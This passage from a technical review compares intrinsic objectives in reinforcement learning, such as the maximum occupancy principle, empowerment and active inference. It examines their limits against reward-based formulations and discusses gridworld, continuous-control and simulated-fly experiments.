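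Other objectives fail in ways that are easier to fix. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that wants a high return with little variance. It randomly receives a reward of 0 or 1, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If it dislikes variance enough, it picks the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. A policy based only on the current state cannot do this, but adding the earlier reward to the state solves the problem.

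### Why memory does not help

Adding memory can't turn entropy into a reward. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways of stating an objective. For each ordered pair, they determined whether the first could produce every ranking of policies that the second could, considering only policies that depend on the current state.

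One of the 17 formalisms that Subramani and colleagues compare scores each complete trajectory, by any rule, and ranks policies by their expected score. This covers every reward that depends on the past. Another, regularised reinforcement learning, takes a Markov reward and adds a term that depends on the action probabilities. MOP has this form. Subramani and colleagues prove that some regularised objectives cannot be expressed by any trajectory score.

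Their example uses entropy as a penalty. In a world with two possible trajectories and equal rewards, the agent prefers either trajectory for certain to any mixture of the two. No reward function over trajectories can represent this preference. If it scores the trajectories $a$ and $b$, a mixture that takes the first with probability $p$ scores $pa + (1-p)b$, which can't be lower than both. MOP reverses the sign, so the agent prefers a mixture, but a mixture can't score higher than both trajectories either. Both preferences depend on how likely the agent was to do something else, which even a full record of what it did doesn't include.

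They prove a similar result for nonlinear objectives, which apply a function to the expected return. Suppose an agent wants at least an even chance of some outcome but doesn't care about raising the chance further. A trajectory score would either favour the outcome, making the agent want it for certain, or give the agent no reason to want it at all.

Entropy-regularised reward objectives also can't express some goals. Suppose an agent moves back and forth between a kitchen and a hall, starting in either with equal probability. In each room it can press a left or a right button, and both take it to the other room. A designer wants it to press different buttons in the two rooms but doesn't mind which is which. For "left in the kitchen, right in the hall" to beat "left in both", right must earn more reward than left in the hall. For "right in the kitchen, left in the hall" to beat "right in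 both", left must earn more than right in the hall. These requirements contradict each other, and an entropy term doesn't help because all four policies have zero entropy. A nonlinear objective can express the goal. The designer assigns a reward of 1 each to right in the kitchen and left in the hall, assigns −1 each to the other two choices, and ranks policies by the absolute value of their expected return.

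MOP's action entropy rewards unpredictability, which is different from variety. Someone who alternates daily between pasta and rice has a varied diet, but anyone who knows what they ate yesterday can predict what they will eat today. If the state includes yesterday's meal, a Markov reward can express a preference for this variety by assigning 1 to eating something different. A MOP agent with the same memory would get no action entropy from always alternating meals.

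Evidence that animals vary their behaviour is therefore not enough to show that they pursue something other than reward. The evidence would have to show that they prefer acting unpredictably to following a fixed pattern that is just as varied, even when unpredictability brings no other benefit, such as escaping a predator.

Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of the broadest formalisms, which can express entropy objectives and much else, is tractable to optimise in general. MOP is easier to optimise because it has a Bellman equation. They also note that, in a world with finitely many trajectories, any ranking that a trajectory score can't produce must violate independence or continuity. Someone who thinks preferences should satisfy both axioms may therefore see little to gain from the broader formalisms.

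### A reward that changes during learning

A defender of reward could let the reward change. In *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) study goals that are convex functions of how often the agent visits each state and takes each action. They show that a fixed reward can't always express these goals, and recast the problem as a game in which one player chooses a policy to maximise the current reward and the other keeps changing the reward. The method relies on Fenchel duality, which represents a convex function by its tangents. Each tangent is linear, so it defines an ordinary reward.

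*Discovering Policies with DOMiNO* (2022), which uses the same approach to find policies that differ from one another, explains how to set the reward. The reward in each round is the slope of the objective at the agent's average behaviour so far. For entropy in the two-action world, the reward for an action is minus the logarithm of how often the agent has taken it.

Suppose the agent has gone left nine times and right once. The reward is now $-\ln 0.9 = 0.11$ for left and $-\ln 0.1 = 2.30$ for right, so the policy player goes right. After eight more moves to the right, the agent has taken each action nine times and both rewards are 0.69. If it goes right again, left will have the higher reward. An agent that maximises only its current reward can therefore end up with an even mixture on average.

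The slope of discounted action entropy is $-\ln\pi(a|s)$ in any world, which is MOP's reward for an action when $\alpha = 1$. In this sense a MOP agent receives a reward at every step. But if we fix the reward at its values under the even mixture, both actions give 0.69 at every step, and always going left is as good as any other policy. The mixture is the unique best policy only because the reward for going left would fall if the agent went left more often.

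Satinder Singh co-wrote both "Reward is enough" and "Reward is enough for convex MDPs". The similar titles are fair if a reward may change in response to the agent's behaviour. Such a reward is a good way to train an agent, but it doesn't fully define the agent's goal, because we also need the curved objective to know how the reward should change.

### Whether any number counts as a reward

The reward hypothesis refers to a "received scalar signal", and $-\ln\pi$ is a scalar that the agent can calculate. A defender of the hypothesis could say that it requires nothing more.

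Redescribing the actions can even turn entropy into a Markov reward. Instead of choosing left or right, the agent chooses the bias $p$ of a coin, and the environment tosses the coin and moves the agent. The reward for choosing $p$ is $-p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$. The best policy is always to choose $p = 1/2$, so there is a deterministic optimal policy, as there should be for a Markov reward. Independence causes no problem either, because a history now records which coin the agent chose as well as where it went. Bowling and colleagues allow for something similar when they consider a designer who sees more than the agent does. A designer who could see the agent's action probabilities could reward the agent for their entropy.

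This reply is mathematically correct, but it changes what a reward depends on. In Murphy's column of cells, or in any ordinary task, we can work out the reward by watching what happens, but with the redescribed actions we also have to know what the agent might have done.

If a reward may be any number calculated from the agent's policy, the reward hypothesis loses most of its content, because few goals remain that reward can't express. Subramani and colleagues identify one kind of goal that remains, which ranks considerations in strict order of priority. Suppose an agent always prefers the policy with the lower chance of death, however small the difference, and considers entropy only when the chances are equal. No single number can represent this ranking if the chance of death can take any value in a range. Each value would need its own interval of scores, separate from all the others, so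 each interval would contain a different rational number, but there are more values in the range than there are rational numbers.

The broad hypothesis therefore rules something out, but not MOP, empowerment or active inference, so it isn't an argument against them. The narrow hypothesis, about Markov rewards, does conflict with MOP, and the two-action world is a counterexample to it if we count unpredictability as a possible goal. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote write that MOP "departs from reward-based formulations", which is true if reward means Markov reward. But only the penalty for uneven choices departs from reward, and the remaining term, $\ln k$, is an ordinary reward.

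### Goals that cannot be compared

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, object to a different axiom, completeness. It requires an agent to rank any two experiences or be indifferent between them, and they doubt that all goals work this way. Happiness and justice may have no common measure, and the same may be true of walking on the beach and eating breakfast. They cite the philosopher Ruth Chang, who points out that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length or mass.

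A reward function can represent indifference between two options, but not the lack of preference that comes from being unable to compare them. If you are indifferent between an apple and a banana, you should prefer a slightly better apple to the banana. But someone who can't decide between a career in music and one in medicine may still be unable to decide after the orchestra offers slightly more money.

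Abel and colleagues advise researchers to recognise what the axioms require of a goal and to remain open to other ways of describing one, but they don't want to abandon reward. They say the reward hypothesis hardly deserves to be called a dogma, since Sutton meant it to organise people's thinking and it led to many of the field's best-known results.

One alternative is to treat some goals as constraints. Bowling and colleagues discuss an autonomous taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. A designer could avoid weighting these goals by maximising one and requiring the others to meet a minimum on average. But they show that such goals can violate both independence and continuity. Continuity fails because no improvement in the main goal can make up for missing the minimum.

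Incomparable goals are a problem for both the reward hypothesis and entropy objectives. MOP gives every future a single number, so it has to rank the walk against the breakfast by how many nats of future action each makes possible. Empowerment and expected free energy also use a single number, measured in bits. Ringstrom's honey badger comes closest to keeping its goals separate, but it still compares drinking with fetching honey by how much each changes its empowerment.

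## What gridworld experiments show

Most of the evidence that intrinsic objectives can produce purposive behaviour comes from gridworlds, simulated grids in which an agent moves one cell at a time. In most of these experiments, the grid is small enough to compute the agent's best policy exactly, so any odd behaviour comes from the objective or the world rather than from a failure to learn.

### Four rooms with food

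Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues put a MOP agent in an arena of four rooms, each five cells by five, with doorways between them and food in one corner of each. On open floor the agent can move to any of the eight neighbouring cells or stay where it is, which gives it nine actions. It has fewer beside a wall because it can't choose to walk into one. In the main comparison, every step uses 1 unit of energy, every step on a food cell adds 10, and the agent can store up to 100. An agent with no energy is dead and can only stay still.

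The researchers compared the MOP agent with two other agents that had the same body. One chose its actions at random, and the other was rewarded for survival, with a bonus for food about 100,000 times smaller than its reward for staying alive. To vary the survival-reward agent's behavior, they made it ε-greedy, meaning that it acted at random with probability ε and otherwise took its best action. They set ε at 0.45, the value at which it survived as long as the MOP agent. On open floor, it therefore took its best action 60% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time.

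In runs of 50,000 steps, the MOP agent used all four rooms and visited every cell unless the meals were small. The reward agent spent most of its time around one food source and made only brief trips elsewhere. The random walker starved before exploring much of the arena. When the MOP agent had only 5 units of energy left, it headed for food with almost no variation.

This is good evidence of purposive behaviour, though not a full test. The agent reached food from many places, and far more reliably than the random walker. It also went through the doorways, which Moreno-Bote and colleagues would call bottlenecks. A MOP agent avoids such places, where few actions are available, unless they lead to many future paths. But nobody closed a doorway to see whether the agent would take another route.

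Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also compared the MOP agent with one rewarded for both eating and entropy. The second agent ate less as they gave entropy more weight, much as a MOP agent eats less when it has a larger energy store. An agent with no reward for food can therefore seek food as often as a food-rewarded one, provided its body makes it hungry often enough.

### A prey and its predator

In another experiment, the agent was a prey animal with a small home that its predator couldn't enter. The only food was in a corner of the shared arena, and an obstacle in the middle left a passage on either side. One meal filled the prey's energy store, which held between 13 and 20 units, so the prey had to leave home often. The predator followed a fixed random rule that favoured moves towards the prey. A step directly towards the prey was about 55 times as likely as a step directly away from it.

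The MOP agent often approached the predator, led it round the obstacle, and reached the food while the predator was still behind. It went clockwise and anticlockwise almost equally often, whereas an ε-greedy survival-reward agent, again matched for lifetime, went clockwise in up to 90% of its circuits. The MOP agent ran from the predator when it had plenty of energy, but risked capture to reach the food when it had little.

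Here an obstacle blocks the direct route, and the entropy-based agent still reaches the food, much as James's frog gets round the rim of the jar. The survival-reward agent also reaches it, usually by going clockwise. The agents therefore differ in the variety of their routes, not in purpose. An even split between directions would not be impressive on its own, since a random walker would probably show one too if it lived long enough.

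The experiment does isolate a preference for unpredictability, because the predator can't learn and so the prey gains no safety by being hard to predict. The MOP agent varies its direction because its objective favours varied actions. A real predator might learn that its prey always turns the same way, which would give even a reward maximiser a reason to vary its route.

### Are the reward agents a fair comparison?

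Matching lifetimes answers the objection that the reward agent looks dull only because it is more careful. But an ε-greedy agent is equally likely to act at random in every state, so with ε at 0.45 it does so as often when it is about to starve as when it has just eaten. A MOP agent acts randomly mostly when a wrong move would do little harm. Some of the difference in the four rooms therefore comes from how the agents randomise rather than what they pursue.

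The food bonus matters too, because without it a survival-reward agent could behave much like a MOP agent. Suppose the agent never acts at random against its own interest and can fill its energy store with one meal. As long as it has enough energy to get back to food, it can live forever, so every action that keeps it within range is equally good. If it breaks ties at random, it will wander until it has just enough energy left to reach food, then go back, eat, and wander again.

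Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues' simulations of active inference support this. In the four-room gridworld, an active-inference agent with exactly uniform preferences over living states acted to survive, and its behaviour varied because many actions scored equally well. When they gave it even a very slight preference for a food cell, it went there and stayed. The reward agent's food bonus is the same kind of preference.

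The gridworld results show that an ordinary reward agent with uniform noise behaves less variably than a MOP agent that survives as long. They don't show that a survival reward must make an agent settle in one place. A better baseline would be an agent that is rewarded for surviving and chooses actions by a softmax, so that it randomises more when its options differ less in expected reward.

### The noisy room and the pet

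The experiments described above gave no weight to unpredictable results. To test the effect of this weight, $\beta$, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues made one of the four rooms noisy, so that any action there moved the agent to a random neighbouring cell or left it where it was. In the middle of the room, each action has nine equally likely results, with an entropy of 2.20 nats, so an agent with $\beta = 0.3$ gains an extra 0.66 nats at each step. The agent also loses nothing by choosing evenly among its actions, because they all have the same effect.

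The agent spent more time in the noisy room as $\beta$ rose, and less as $\gamma$ rose because it couldn't steer itself to food there. The designers consider some attraction to noise realistic, since people also prefer noisy sources under certain conditions. An engineer might disagree, since the bonus doesn't distinguish a rich environment from a useless one.

The unpredictability can also come from another creature. The agent shared a five-by-five arena with a pet that moved at random. A fence down the middle column stopped the pet but not the agent, which could open or close the fence with a lever in one corner. Neither creature needed food or could die. The agent's state included the pet's position, so the pet's random moves counted towards the state entropy.

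With $\beta = 0$, the fence was open about half the time, because the agent treated the lever as just another action. With $\beta = 1$, it was open almost all the time. A pet beside the closed fence, away from the outer walls, has six possible next cells, or 1.79 nats of entropy. Opening the fence raises this to nine cells and 2.20 nats. To keep the fence open, the agent gives up one of its five actions at the lever, which lowers its action entropy by at most 0.22 nats for that step.

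This is the cleanest comparison in the paper, because only $\beta$ changes between the two conditions. It shows that the agent will give up some of its own options to keep the fence open. A stronger test of purpose would be to jam the lever and provide another way to let the pet out.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call the behaviour a basic form of altruism, but the agent values the pet's unpredictability rather than its welfare. If the pet walked the same loop every day, the agent would gain no state entropy from its movements, however much the pet enjoyed the extra space.

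### Three objectives and hidden food

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also ran an empowerment agent in the four rooms. It looked five steps ahead and moved greedily to the most empowered cell it could reach. It settled in the middle of a room, went to the food whenever its energy ran low, and then returned. This behavior was purposive, since it kept the agent fed, but the agent visited little of the arena. *Empowerment, Free Energy Principle and Maximum Occupancy Principle Compared* (2023), an earlier paper by Moreno-Bote and Ramírez-Ruiz, found that empowerment and free-energy agents also kept to a small set of states, while MOP agents explored.

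In those worlds the agents knew where the food was. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote compared all three objectives in their hidden-food world, a five-by-five grid with food sources in two opposite corners. An agent has to visit a corner to check whether it has food. At each step, a full source has a 20% chance of becoming empty, and an empty one has a 20% chance of refilling. The agent can store 30 units of energy, and a meal adds up to 15.

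The MOP agent often moved between the food sources. When its energy was above about 15, it varied its actions widely and ranged over the grid, but below that level it headed for food. The active-inference agent had uniform preferences over living states and a low preference for death, and it chose actions by a softmax with precision $d$. Its behaviour also became less varied as its energy fell, so this kind of change is not unique to MOP.

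At low precision the active-inference agent explored, and at high precision it chose a source and stayed. With $d = 0.5$ it lived for 539 steps on average, and with $d = 10$ for 4,883. The entropy of its position fell from 2.7 to 0.7 nats over the same range, which is like going from 15 equally used cells to two. At $d = 0.8$, it had a similar lifespan and a similar policy entropy to the MOP agent, but it still used the grid differently:

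| | MOP | Active inference at $d = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|
| Trips between sources per 1,000 steps | 13.3 | 3.8 |
| Time spent on a food source | 26% | 41% |
| Time spent two or more steps from the nearest source | 42% | 22% |

This comparison is fairer than the one with ε-greedy agents, because both agents can act more randomly when less is at stake. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote tried a range of precisions and found none that matched the MOP agent's combination of survival and exploration.

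The trips are nevertheless poor evidence of purpose. The sources are eight moves apart, and after eight steps an agent that last saw the other source full can be only 51% confident that it still is. An agent that waits eight steps at an empty source has an 83% chance of getting a meal there, so waiting is the better plan for survival. This is why the cautious active-inference agents live so long. The MOP agent travels because travelling makes its behaviour more varied. A better test of purpose would count how often a hungry agent finds one source empty and then goes to the other.

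We also cannot attribute the difference in trips to a single feature of the objectives. An agent in this grid has five actions in every living state, since it may try to walk into a wall. The MOP agent is therefore equivalent to a survival-reward agent that receives $\ln 5$ per step and is penalised for favouring some actions over others. The active-inference agent has no such penalty. It also has a separate reason to stand on a source, because doing so reduces ambiguity by $\ln 2$ (0.69 nats) whether or not there is food. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote acknowledge that an active-inference agent would explore more widely in a world with uncertainty in many places.

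The result also depends on the penalty for death. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote calculate that the agent's stated preferences imply a penalty of about 1,382, but they use 100 because it produces an agent that both survives and explores. MOP is therefore compared with a more exploratory agent than the higher penalty would produce. At 1,382, the agent lives longer, uses less of the grid and becomes almost deterministic when its energy is low. At a penalty of zero, agents with a precision below about 2.5 prefer being nearly starved to being full, but the penalty hardly matters at high precision.

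The empowerment agent went to one source and explored a little around it. It looked only five steps ahead, so it couldn't take the other source into account. Looking ten steps ahead would have solved this but would have required far more computation. The agent may therefore have stayed near one source as much because of its short horizon as because of its objective.

### Bridges, caves and tools

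*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* describes an empowerment agent that can rebuild its world, a three-dimensional world of blocks inspired by Minecraft. The agent can walk, climb one block, pick up a block, put it down or destroy it. For each of its twelve actions, it simulates 1,000 random sequences of 15 further actions and counts the different places where those sequences end. It then takes the action with the highest count. The count is only a rough estimate of how many places the agent could reach, because there are about 15 quadrillion possible sequences.

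In one world, a stream of lava separated the agent from a larger area. Being next to lava was fatal. The agent usually picked up a block from a safe distance, placed it over the stream and crossed. It received no reward for reaching the other side and did not plan to build a bridge. Holding the block and placing it over the lava each gave the agent more places to go, so it only had to choose the best next state.

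In another world, lava spread from the opposite corner every five turns. In about 50 trials the agent never died. Most often it put down a block and stood on it as an island. Sometimes it dug a cave, sealed the roof and tunnelled underground, and sometimes it stopped the lava with a dam and a trench. All the trials began identically, but random sampling varied the agent's early moves, and its solution depended on which blocks it had already moved.

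This behavior passes the purposive test more strongly than any other in these experiments. The agent preserved its freedom of movement by different means as its circumstances changed, and a random walker would have had little chance of building a sealed cave. But the test was limited because the agent had an exact model of how lava spreads, and only its own position counted as an outcome, which made it pursue mobility in particular. Some of the islands were a single block, on which the agent then did nothing.

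The researchers did not test a reward-based agent for comparison. They accept that a large penalty for touching lava would also teach an agent to avoid it, but argue that such an agent would have no reason to build bridges or enlarge its cave. That is true if the penalty for lava is the only reward, but a reward for the number of reachable places, which is what their agent maximises, would give an agent reason to do both.

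Another of their experiments shows how much an agent's behavior depends on its body. Three agents with the same objective spent 1,000 turns in a small world filled with earth up to the fifth layer. The one that could climb built staircases. The one that could fly removed blocks, which were only in its way. The one that could do neither usually stayed where it was, because it could never get out of a hole. The places it could reach by digging still counted toward its empowerment, although it never dug.

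Mastrogiuseppe and Moreno-Bote (2024), in *Playful and Exploratory Behavior from the Maximum Occupancy Principle*, report that MOP agents in navigation tasks play with objects and use them as tools to reach larger regions. The tool use is better evidence of purpose than the play, because an agent that uses an object to reach new space has found a means to an end, whereas an agent pushing an object around may only be adding to its range of actions.

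### What a known world leaves out

The agents in these experiments knew how their worlds worked, apart from whether a hidden source currently held food. The prey knew the probability of each of the predator's moves, and the agent in the four rooms knew that running out of energy would end all its choices. An animal or robot that learned only from its own experience could not learn this by dying, because it would have no second attempt. These experiments show what an agent would do with such knowledge, but not how it would get it.

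Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues accept that a complete theory needs an account of learning. They suggest that an agent could estimate transition probabilities by counting observed transitions, and start with optimistic or pessimistic values. With nine actions, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\beta = 0$, no state can have a value above 220 nats. An optimistic agent could give every unfamiliar state that value and lower it as it discovered walls, hunger and danger.

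Learning also changes what the entropy bonus does. Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, in *Merits of Curiosity* (2025), simulated agents that started with no knowledge of their environment. Each agent initially assumed that an untried action was equally likely to lead to any state, and updated this estimate with experience. In a world of 100 states, an untried action therefore seems to have 4.61 nats of state entropy. If it leads to the same state every time, the estimate falls to 2.97 nats after one try and 0.78 after nine. An agent with a positive $\beta$ will at first favor untried actions, as a curious agent would. As it learns, it will continue to favor truly random actions over those that prove reliable.

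Gruaz and colleagues compared MOP with five other intrinsic rewards, including novelty, information gain and a simplified form of empowerment. They measured how quickly each agent discovered new states, how accurate its model of the world became, and how evenly it visited the states. The rankings depended heavily on the environment, but with few exceptions, information gain was best for discovery and accuracy, and novelty was best for visiting states evenly. A combination of the two came close to the best result on all three measures.

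In the four rooms, the MOP agent did very well at something close to discovering new states, but it was compared with a reward agent and a random walker. When it was compared with objectives designed for exploration, in worlds that the agents had to learn, MOP had no general advantage. MOP doesn't reward learning as such, so this result doesn't count against it as a theory of what agents pursue, but it weakens the case for using MOP to explore an unfamiliar place.

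## What continuous control experiments show

Continuous control is a harder test of an intrinsic objective than a gridworld, where an agent can stop or reverse at any step. A body with weight has momentum, so an agent that controls one has to apply forces before it needs their effects. The agent also has to keep the body upright or moving before it can use the body for anything else.

### Holding a pole up and swinging it about

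Jung and colleagues simulated a pendulum with a motor at its pivot. The motor was too weak to lift the pole in one movement, so the agent had to swing it back and forth to build up speed. Every 0.2 seconds, the agent chose whichever of five torques would lead to the next state with the highest three-step empowerment. It swung the pole up from its hanging position and balanced it there. An optimal controller designed explicitly to reach the top quickly behaved in nearly the same way.

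The agent has more control at the top because gravity magnifies small displacements there, but pulls the pole back near the bottom. Without friction, a small constant torque applied for 0.6 seconds moves this pendulum 1.8 times as far from upright as it does from hanging. When noise is low, this difference gives an agent that senses only the angle an extra $\log_2 1.8 = 0.85$ bits. No position of the pendulum is fatal, so the agent isn't just avoiding death. But Jung and colleagues acknowledge that the agent would fail if someone wanted the pole held at a slant.

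The same method kept a simulated bicycle upright from a wide range of starting angles. It also brought an acrobot, a two-part figure that hangs from a bar and can bend only at the hips, into a balanced handstand. The acrobot's two basic actions, full torque in either direction, can't hold a handstand, so Jung and colleagues added a ready-made "balance" action from a conventional controller. The agent still had to swing itself close enough to the handstand for this action to work. The researchers also chose the horizon and the amount of noise for each task by trial and error.

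In a further test, the agent had to learn how the pendulum moved. It settled into good behaviour after 3 episodes, while RMAX, a reward-based algorithm that seeks out unvisited states, needed between 23 and 165, depending on how finely it divided the states. RMAX did somewhat better in the end, by the measure it was optimising. The objectives alone don't explain the difference in speed, because the empowerment agent's model could generalise from one state to its neighbours, while RMAX had to visit each cell of its grid separately.

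Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues gave a MOP agent a cart on a short track, with a pole hinged to the top. The agent dies if the pole leans more than 36 degrees or the cart reaches either end of the track. While alive, it can push hard or gently in either direction, or do nothing. It moved the cart over a wide stretch of the track and swung the pole from side to side, which the researchers compare to dancing. An agent rewarded for surviving kept the pole almost vertical while the cart moved back and forth around the middle.

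Both agents have the same five actions in every living state, so their objectives differ only in the MOP agent's penalty for favouring some actions over others, as in the hidden-food world.

The reward agent probably holds the pole upright because of how Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues calculated values. They computed values at grid points and interpolated between them, so a state near the limit takes on some of the low value of death. They say instead that the agent keeps the pole upright because this is the safest position. But the physics is deterministic, and in their main comparison this agent never acts at random, so a swing that it can always catch is as safe as no swing. With $\gamma = 0.98$, both have a value of $1/(1-0.98) = 50$. They also tested a reward agent that acted at random often enough to match the MOP agent's lifetime. That agent had a real reason to be careful, and its behaviour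 also varied little.

An empowerment agent on the same cart kept the pole near vertical with constant small corrections. Its movements varied only because it estimated empowerment from random samples, and a more precise estimate made them more regular.

In another version, pushes on the right half of the track failed with probability $\eta$. With $\beta = 0$, the MOP agent spent less time there as $\eta$ rose. With $\beta = 1$, it spent the most time there at an intermediate value of $\eta$. This makes sense because a push that always fails is as predictable as one that always works, and the outcome is most uncertain when pushes fail half the time. For some values of $\beta$ and $\eta$, the attraction to the noisy side could shorten the agent's life considerably.

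### Soft actor-critic without reward

The cart and pole have only four continuous variables, so a grid of about 1.8 million states can cover them. A walking robot has far too many variables for this, and its agent has to learn approximate values from experience. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues used soft actor-critic, an algorithm that Tuomas Haarnoja and colleagues published in 2018 for maximising reward and action entropy together:

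$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\Big(r(s_t,a_t) + \alpha H(A|s_t)\Big)\right]$$

The algorithm trains two kinds of neural network. The critic estimates $Q(s,a)$, the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$, by making its estimates agree with

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s',a') - \alpha\ln\pi(a'|s')\big]$$

The actor is the policy, which learns to choose actions with probabilities roughly proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}$. Both networks learn from a store of past experience, so the agent doesn't need a model of its world.

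Soft actor-critic uses an entropy term to aid learning. If the reward is always zero, an ordinary reward learner has nothing to learn, but a soft actor-critic agent still maximizes entropy. With $r = 0$, $Q$ becomes the expected future action entropy, and the actor's target becomes the softmax policy of a MOP agent with $\beta = 0$.

The entropy of continuous actions depends on the units used to measure them and can be negative. The robot in this experiment has eight joints, each with a torque between −1 and 1. If it chooses evenly over that range, its entropy is $8\ln 2 = 5.55$ nats per step. If death counts as 0, the agent has a strong reason to stay alive. If the unit were ten times as large, the same torques would run from −0.1 to 0.1. The highest possible entropy would then be $8\ln 0.2 = -12.9$ nats per step, and the agent would do better to die at once. Entropy is never negative with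 a finite list of actions, so this problem can't arise there.

### The quadruped

Ant is a simulated four-legged robot. It dies if its torso height leaves the range from 0.3 to 1.0, which happens if it falls over or jumps too high. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues trained five agents without reward for 3 million steps each. The agents learned to stay upright and walk around, and they sometimes jumped, spun or moved their legs up and down.

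The survival-reward agents acted at random often enough to match the MOP agents' average lifetime. The MOP agents travelled much further from their starting point and moved at a wide range of speeds, while the survival-reward agents' most common speed was near zero. The MOP agents gain entropy by varying their torques, which happens to move the body, but their objective does not reward distance.

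In a second experiment, the agent started with 200 units of energy, used one per step, and could store up to 400. A food source 2.8 distance units away gave the agent 25 units of energy when it came close. The MOP agents went directly to the food, then made random excursions away from it. They reached it much faster than the reward agents, although their paths varied more. One of the five reward agents often failed to reach the food, and Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues left it out of the analysis.

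This is stronger evidence than the gridworld results in one respect, because the agents had to learn how to walk as well as where to go. It is still not a full test of purpose, because the food was always in the same place and nothing blocked the way. The reward agents also had the same handicap as in the gridworlds, because they acted at random as often in mid-stride, when a wrong torque can unbalance the body, as they did at rest.

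A third experiment made half of the arena noisy by randomly raising or lowering each of the body's readings by a fixed percentage. The state-entropy bonus was the same for any percentage above zero, but larger disturbances made a fall more likely. With 1% noise, agents with a positive $\beta$ preferred the noisy half, and agents with $\beta = 0$ had no clear preference. With 5% or 7% noise, agents with a low $\beta$ avoided the noisy half. This change shows that the agents were weighing unpredictability against the risk of falling.

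### A network of neurons as the world

The same principle can control something other than a body. In *Controlled maximal variability along with reliable performance in recurrent neural networks*, Mastrogiuseppe and Moreno-Bote treat a simulated network of 100 neurons with random, fixed connections as the agent's world. A separate controller reads the neurons' activity and injects currents into them to maximise the discounted entropy of its own choices. The researchers present this as a hypothesis about why brain activity is so variable.

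The controller has no more choices once the network enters a terminal state. In one task, this happens when the network's total activity gets too high. In another, it happens when certain neurons leave a permitted region, which can be shaped like a symbol. The controller learned to keep those neurons inside the region while they moved freely, so over time they drew the symbol. It could also switch between regions depending on context.

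The controller kept its currents varied while the network was far from a terminal state and restricted them as the network approached one. It also directed much of the variation into combinations of neurons that didn't affect the constraint, just as a person carrying a full cup can move their elbow freely as long as the cup stays level. The network therefore performed reliably even though its activity varied. The objective explains this variation, but the symbol comes entirely from the boundary the researchers set.

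### Empowerment with longer horizons and more agents

Jung and colleagues had to list every possible sequence of actions, which limited them to a few steps. Stas Tiomkin and colleagues (2024) avoided this in *Intrinsic motivation in dynamical control systems*. As *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* explains, they used the linear approximation described earlier, which works for action sequences and future periods of any length. One experiment in the later paper looks 130 steps ahead.

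The later paper extends the method to several agents by treating each agent's actions as noise in the others' channels. When one agent changes how it would spread its effort, the noise for the others changes too, so the algorithm recalculates each agent's best response in turn until no agent can gain by changing only its own response.

In the first experiment, an elastic tendon joined the tips of two pendulums. Each agent controlled the torque at its own hinge and sensed only its own angle. When one agent was much stronger, it usually held its pendulum upright while the tendon held the other down. When they were about equally strong, both pendulums could stand upright, although each agent generally had less empowerment than a dominant agent did. An agent with a torque limit below about 0.5 never got its pendulum upright. When the researchers had the second agent maximise the first agent's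 empowerment instead of its own, the first could get its pendulum upright with less torque than before.

The second experiment simulated a flock of 125 agents that moved at constant speed and tended to turn towards their neighbours' average heading. Without further control, they all ended up moving in the same direction, and each lost most of its ability to change its heading. When each agent also steered to maximise its own empowerment, the flock formed a band in which two streams moved in opposite directions. In a flock of 100 with one leader, all the other agents maximised the leader's empowerment. These followers lined up with each other, and the leader moved in the opposite direction.

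Nobody programmed the two streams, but they depend on what the agents sense. The paper contrasts them with earlier work by Henry Charlesworth and Matthew Turner (2019), whose agents tried to keep as many different future views open as possible and formed a cohesive flock with a shared heading. Both objectives favour keeping options open, but they produced opposite kinds of group because the options were headings in the first case and views in the second.

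### Twenty objectives in one fly

Most of these experiments compare agents with each other, but Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026) compare agents with real animals in *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*. They tested 20 intrinsic objectives in the same simulated fruit-fly body to see which produced behaviour and internal activity most like a real fly's.

The animal data came from Luke Brezovec and colleagues (2023), who recorded brain activity in nine flies. Each fly walked in darkness for 30 minutes on a ball floating on air, with its head fixed in place. The flies had no task and nothing to smell. Activity in a region called the inferior posterior slope weakly predicted whether a fly would turn left or right 8 to 15 seconds later.

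The simulated fly has vision, smell and a sense of its own body. Every tenth of a second, its policy picks one of seven ready-made movements: forward, left, hard left, right, hard right, stop or groom. Kutscher and colleagues trained one policy per objective for 50 million decisions, or about 58 days of simulated time, in arenas with obstacles and sources of odour. They then stopped the learning, removed the fly's sight and smell, put it on a virtual ball, and recorded nine 30-minute runs per policy.

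Seven of the objectives reward curiosity, measured for example by prediction errors. Three reward reaching states unlike those the agent has visited. The other ten reward control and include four versions of empowerment. MOP was not among the 20 objectives, so the study doesn't test it directly.

Nine of the 20 policies either never turned or turned in only one direction. Under one version of empowerment, the agent turned right about 500 times a minute and never turned left. Under another it never turned, and under the other two it turned almost entirely one way. The flies turned about 15 times a minute, in both directions. An agent trained with an ordinary reward for finding an odour source also turned only to the right, but it had no odour to follow on the ball, so this is weak evidence about reward in general.

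### DIAYN

The objective that matched the flies best was DIAYN, short for "Diversity is all you need", which Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues published in 2019. It is a method of skill discovery, in which an agent learns a set of distinct behaviours without being told what they should be, usually so that it can use them for tasks later. At the start of each episode, the agent receives a random label $Z$, called a skill. It then maximises

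$$I(S;Z) + H(A|S,Z)$$

The first term is the information that the agent's state gives about its skill. This term resembles empowerment, but uses a long-lasting way of behaving instead of a sequence of actions. The second term is the entropy of the agent's actions given its state and skill.

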